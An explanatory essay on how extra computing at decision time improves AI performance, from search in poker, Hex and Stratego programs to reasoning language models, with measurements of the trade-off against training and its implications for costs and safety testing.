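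The test is a little unfair to the blueprint, because Libratus was not designed to play from it in the last two rounds, where the blueprint only supplies estimates for the search. A program designed to play without search would have used more of its memory for those rounds. Baby Tartanian8 was such a program, trained for about 2 million core-hours, and the blueprint without search played about evenly against it.

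Converting these results into a compute-equivalent gain would require a series of larger blueprints playing without search, but Modicum offers a rough substitute. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours, and Baby Tartanian8 had about 2,900 times as much training. Brown and colleagues found that Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 57 ± 13 mbb/hand without search and won by 6 ± 5 with it, so search made up for the difference in training in this matchup.

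The true gain could be well below 2,900 if Baby Tartanian8 used its training inefficiently. Modicum's result against Slumbot gives reason to suspect this. Slumbot had about 360 times as much training as Modicum but beat the Modicum blueprint by only 11 ± 8 mbb/hand. With search, Modicum won by the same amount. That is an improvement of 22 mbb/hand, compared with 63 against Baby Tartanian8, so the value of search evidently depends on the opponent too.

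Even so, search needed little computing to produce this improvement. At 0.02 core-hours per hand, Modicum could play about 90 million hands before its searches used as much computing as Baby Tartanian8's training.

Brown's figure has also varied. In a passage about language models, Latent Space's notes to a later podcast interview with him, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of test-time compute with a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger.

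### Go, Hex and Stratego

Brown also cites AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program from the AI company DeepMind. He says it beats any human by a huge margin when it has a couple of minutes per move, but plays much worse than top humans when it has to move instantly. This comparison removes search only from play after training. During training, programs of this kind use search to choose stronger moves in games against themselves, and the network learns from those games, so even the instant version owes much of its strength to search.

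Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of up to 9×9 with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero's method. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes, or positions in the search tree.

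In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search at the same playing strength, until the search was down to a single node. Brown, apparently citing this result, rounds the 15 to ten. At Jones's rate, going from one node to 512 is worth about 200 times as much training, and matching 100,000 times as much training would require about 760,000 times as much search. The rate may not hold in poker, because Hex has no hidden information, but it comes from varying both training and search over a wide range, while the poker figure compares some search with none.

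Jones had expected compute at test time to achieve much more than the same amount in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. In Jones's explanation, the two differ because search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve play across every position that could arise. Likewise in poker, a blueprint has to spread its buckets over the whole game, but a search can treat every hand separately in the one subgame it is solving.

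Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, while a hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Search methods like those of Libratus and Pluribus consider every hidden hand the players might hold, which is impossible on Stratego's scale. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, used in the program Ataraxos. One network suggests moves and predicts results, while another generates likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos plays out its options against a sample of these arrangements, then adjusts its strategy for that one decision as if it were still in training.

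Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial project had spent millions without surpassing the best humans. Sokota and colleagues attribute the low cost to a fast game simulator and to learning that needed relatively few games. Because Ataraxos searched before every move, the match doesn't show how much search contributed.

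Search isn't always necessary for superhuman play, even with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, through seven days of self-play on four graphics processors. The network came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months on the game's public two-player ladder and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It apparently chose its actions without search. Adding search might have made it stronger, or allowed it to reach the same level with less training.

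## From poker search to reasoning models

Brown's argument for language models that reason before they answer starts from games, where programs played much better when they could compute for longer before acting. Language models of the early 2020s used almost no compute on each answer. Brown argued that they should improve as the poker programs had if there were a general way to use more, and that some answers would be worth a very high price. That general method was still missing in 2023.

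### Where the argument came from

In Imbue's February 2023 interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown said that researchers were scaling up the training and size of language models while the amount of computing used to run them stayed fixed. He said that how to use extra computing at that stage was a big open question, because the methods from poker and Go were "relatively domain specific".

Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023. Many researchers there were already interested in reasoning, mainly because they expected to run out of training data before computing power and wanted models that learned more from the same data. Brown told the Latent Space podcast that he had wrongly expected a general method to take a long time, while Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought it might not be so hard. The podcast's notes also mention an unconfirmed project on test-time compute that Sutskever worked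 on in 2021.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a *chain of thought*, which is a set of intermediate steps in ordinary text. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), the host credited Brown with pioneering the approach, but Brown claimed only a part in it, "among many others". Brown's work on poker gave him evidence that a general method would be worth finding. The method itself came from research on language models, including work by Wei and colleagues (2022) on prompting models to write out their steps, which Brown cites in his slides.

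### What extra computing could buy before o1

Search produced large gains in games, even counting only the hundredfold gain that Brown and Sandholm's measurements directly support. But two-player games are unusually favourable because self-play leads toward an equilibrium strategy. Brown told Latent Space that an equilibrium is no longer a useful goal outside such games, and that similar self-play in mathematics would produce "really weird behavior". The results in games show that extra computing can help a great deal, but they give little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

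According to Brown's slides, a ChatGPT query without reasoning costs less than a cent. Researchers already knew ways to use more compute on a query. One was majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is selected. Brown reports that this raised the score of Google's mathematical language model Minerva from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems.

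Majority voting levels off before 100 samples, which would cost under a dollar at less than a cent each. Once there are enough samples to identify the model's most common answer, more samples only confirm that answer, even if it is wrong. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, quotes a similar finding by Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who put the plateau at several hundred samples, both for voting and for choosing answers with a second model. However, the share of problems that at least one sample solved kept rising as the number of samples grew 10,000-fold. The samples often included the right answer, but there was no way to pick it out without an automatic checker.

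Low spending was therefore partly a sensible response to weak models. Brown said on No Priors that spending $10 million on running GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have achieved little more than spending $10. He told Latent Space that reasoning would have done almost nothing for the earlier GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not get far at chess by thinking for a thousand years.

A small, informal test with poker problems fits this view. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, weyxie gave simplified poker games to three Anthropic models of different sizes. All three did poorly without reasoning. With reasoning, the two larger models came close to equilibrium play, while the smallest still did poorly. In full poker, however, Silver had found ChatGPT very far from superhuman in 2025, in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*.

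### How a chain of thought differs from a poker search

Poker has exact rules, so a search program can simulate what follows from any action. The program can also score results in chips and use CFR, a solver built for this kind of game. A language model answering a question about law or biology has no comparable rules, score or solver.

Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, provides a partial substitute during training. Brown's slides give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model produced 16 answers to each training question, and the training algorithm scored them and made the model more likely to generate the text of those that beat the group's average. The model's accuracy and the length of its responses increased together during training. OpenAI researchers who worked on o1 told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that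 abilities such as backtracking emerged in that model too.

This resembles CFR, but Libratus also runs CFR during the hand to improve its strategy for the current situation. A reasoning model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so it can only generate more text, and it has to evaluate its own steps unless it can run code or use another outside check. The method works on any question a model can write about, but it lacks CFR's mathematical guarantee that more computation brings the result closer to optimal.

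Francois Chaubard discusses the limits of test-time compute with Brown in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. He argues that a model that has learned only bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, would never discover merge sort, a much faster way, no matter how much test-time compute it used. Brown agrees if the model has seen nothing else, and says this is why training data must be diverse. If the model then has any chance of trying merge sort, the improvement is easy to recognise because the list gets sorted faster. Better training makes the model more likely to try something promising.

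Brown asks each new model to write poker software, for which little open-source code exists. On No Priors in June 2026, he said that recent models had made the algorithms from his doctoral work perhaps 1,000 times faster. But they failed, even with a lot of time, when he asked for a new algorithm better than any in the published research. He thought models might eventually succeed with a more structured set-up, and that each new generation was getting better at this.

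Another doubt is that the method may work only where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. In reply, Brown pointed Latent Space to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes long reports from web sources. No simple test can grade such a report, but the product is popular and Brown thinks it does extremely well. Popularity is weaker evidence than a measured score, but it is some evidence that the method is not strictly limited to mathematics and code.

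### How much scores rise with test-time compute

With o1, OpenAI published the first well-known curves of accuracy against test-time compute. According to *Scaling inference*, each tenfold increase in test-time compute added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, so each further point required more compute than the last.

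Models' thinking times then grew from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes in about a year, according to the host of Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team behind OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown's 2026 slides give thinking times of days or weeks for *scaffolds*, programs that call a model repeatedly and manage its work.

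The broadest measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. When an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, a summary replaced the earlier part. The paper also draws on earlier cybersecurity tests of a partly different set of models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the main results.

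| Tasks | Tokens allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | from 1 million to 10 million | about 25% higher |
| Mathematics and academic questions | from 1 million to 10 million (5 million for one test) | about 22% higher |
| Cybersecurity: length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time | from 2.5 million to 50 million | from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours |
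| Medical conversations | beyond the usual budget | no further gain |

Some of these gains depend on help that users may not have. In half of the main runs and all the cybersecurity runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct and could try again. The main runs allowed up to 999 submissions. A programmer with a good set of tests can give the model similar feedback, but someone asking for medical or legal advice usually can't. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions helped on all five main benchmarks, and that feedback on correctness mattered most for academic questions and one of the two software tests.

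Newer models also make better use of large budgets. In cybersecurity, AISI found that older models levelled off quickly, while those released since about November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the typical budget.

### How much of recent progress it explains

Developers have increased test-time compute while also improving training, so their effects are hard to separate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that compute per task would rise even if models were no less efficient, because they now take on larger tasks. A model that does a week's work will write more text than a model that answers a question. Only an increase in compute on the same task shows that progress is coming from test-time compute.

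The philosopher Toby Ord worries that this kind of progress is expensive to sustain, because users pay for the computing at every use, while developers pay for training once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replies that the price of any given level of ability falls rapidly. It agrees with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough computing, using more computing per answer often seems more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also make new tasks possible, but largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. On this account, progress can't be cleanly divided between training and test-time compute, because much of the training exists to make test-time compute useful.

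Estimates of the trade-off between training and test-time compute are more definite. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per answer to perform equally well. The rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* puts the figure at about 27. Jones's figure for Hex was 15, so language models seem to benefit somewhat less from extra test-time compute than Hex programs do.

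At MIRI's rate, matching a 100,000-fold increase in training would take about 10 million times as much computing per answer. A query that originally cost a cent would then cost $100,000. The rate is unlikely to hold over such a range, and MIRI finds that it varies by task. Larger models gain more from each token on long, hard problems. Models with more training also score higher at every budget, so the best results still require both more training and more computing per answer.

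### Where longer thinking helps little

Some questions hardly benefit from more thinking time. Brown's example on No Priors is Abraham Lincoln's date of birth. A model that doesn't know the date may do slightly better with a little time to think, but a week will not help. Sudoku is the opposite extreme, because a model that can check each attempt against the rules will eventually solve any puzzle, even by guessing randomly. Most tasks fall between the two. On the medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI notes that extra computing helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

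Even where thinking helps, time limits how long a chain of thought can be, because each step depends on the ones before it and the steps must run one after another. Running many attempts in parallel is faster but, according to Brown's slides, uses compute less efficiently. Notes on the lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, add that the attempts may all repeat the same mistake.

Long runs also slow research. Brown told Latent Space that if a model thinks for three weeks, each experiment on it takes at least three weeks, and he called this the strongest case for expecting slower progress. He said on No Priors that "you're bottlenecked by time" if AI systems need long runs to do their best work, so he doubts that they could improve themselves overnight into something far beyond human ability.

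### What an answer is worth

In his 2026 slides, Brown asks how much people would pay for the computing needed to find new life-saving drugs or to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran independent computer checks on all 17 million lines and found no errors.

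Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge did not disclose how much computing the work used. Even with that figure, the case would not isolate the effect of test-time compute. Alpöge describes choosing the approach and guiding Claude to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the work also built on a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. Nobody has reported what the same model would have achieved with less computing, or without Alpöge.

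A better-documented case is OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on it over 88 hours, and about 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, well above the $1 million prize for solving the problem. OpenAI used an internal model whose real cost is unknown. It says a "step change" in that model's performance was one reason it made the attempt.

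Other results were much cheaper. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Brown calls the budget for this result "dirt cheap". Others then got the same disproof from GPT-5.5, a model already on the market, by having it list strategies and steering it toward the promising one. Brown guesses that automating this by trying every strategy would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. But the people steering GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, which made the search easier.

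Brown also estimates that the cost of such a result falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model, every two or three months. This weakens the case for paying a high price now, since a buyer who waits may pay far less. He says OpenAI discourages its staff from spending all their time on open problems for a similar reason, and prefers to work on better models. A high price makes more sense when delay could cause harm, as with a drug that could save lives in the meantime. But a new drug also needs trials in people, and more computing does not make patients respond faster.

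Marcus objects in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that academic mathematics is a tiny market, and that the most impressive results cluster in mathematics and coding because those fields suit language models. AISI's measurements partly support this, since the gains seem strongest where agents can check their own work. But those gains include software engineering and cybersecurity, which have far more paying customers than number theory.

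### Consequences for testing models

A single benchmark score can be misleading when it depends on how much computation the model uses. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its published scores were only a few points above those of GPT-5.4 on some tests, and early reactions were sceptical. Brown explains on the podcast No Priors that GPT-5.4 thought for much longer at its highest setting, and says the improvement was substantial at equal thinking time. He therefore thinks developers should plot scores against tokens, cost or time, or at least state the budget. He says most researchers he talks to agree but keep publishing single numbers because everyone else does.

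The problem is more serious for safety tests, such as those that check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Brown's slides put the usual budget for such a test at under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million, or 100,000 times as much. A spending cap on each query would not solve this, because an attacker could use a scaffold to combine many queries. Testing at full length is also impractical, because the only certain way to learn what a model can do in a month is to run it for a month, and by then its successor may be almost ready.

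Brown proposes measuring performance over a range of budgets and updating safety frameworks to account for heavy spending, a proposal he repeated at a machine-learning conference in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. On No Priors, he suggests projecting the curve beyond the largest budget tested, but says little research exists on how to do this. Expensive tests could also give early warning, since an ability that costs $1 million to draw out today might cost $100 a year later.

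AISI has adopted much of this. It now tests models at several token budgets, including very large ones, and is working on using smaller runs to forecast results at larger budgets, though it lists the reliability of these forecasts as an open question. They could fail because the average score over many tasks can rise smoothly while the score on one dangerous task stays at zero until the budget is large enough. In AISI's own tests, about 8% of cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

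METR also addresses Brown's criticism, but considers a single score adequate when performance levels off at a low budget. For other cases it describes alternatives, such as the highest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. METR also notes that someone with a week to work may choose a different strategy from someone with a day, and the same could be true of an AI agent. The first day of a week-long run may then not reliably predict how an agent would do in a one-day run, and a series of short runs may not reliably predict how it would do in a long one. METR does not know how large this effect is in practice.
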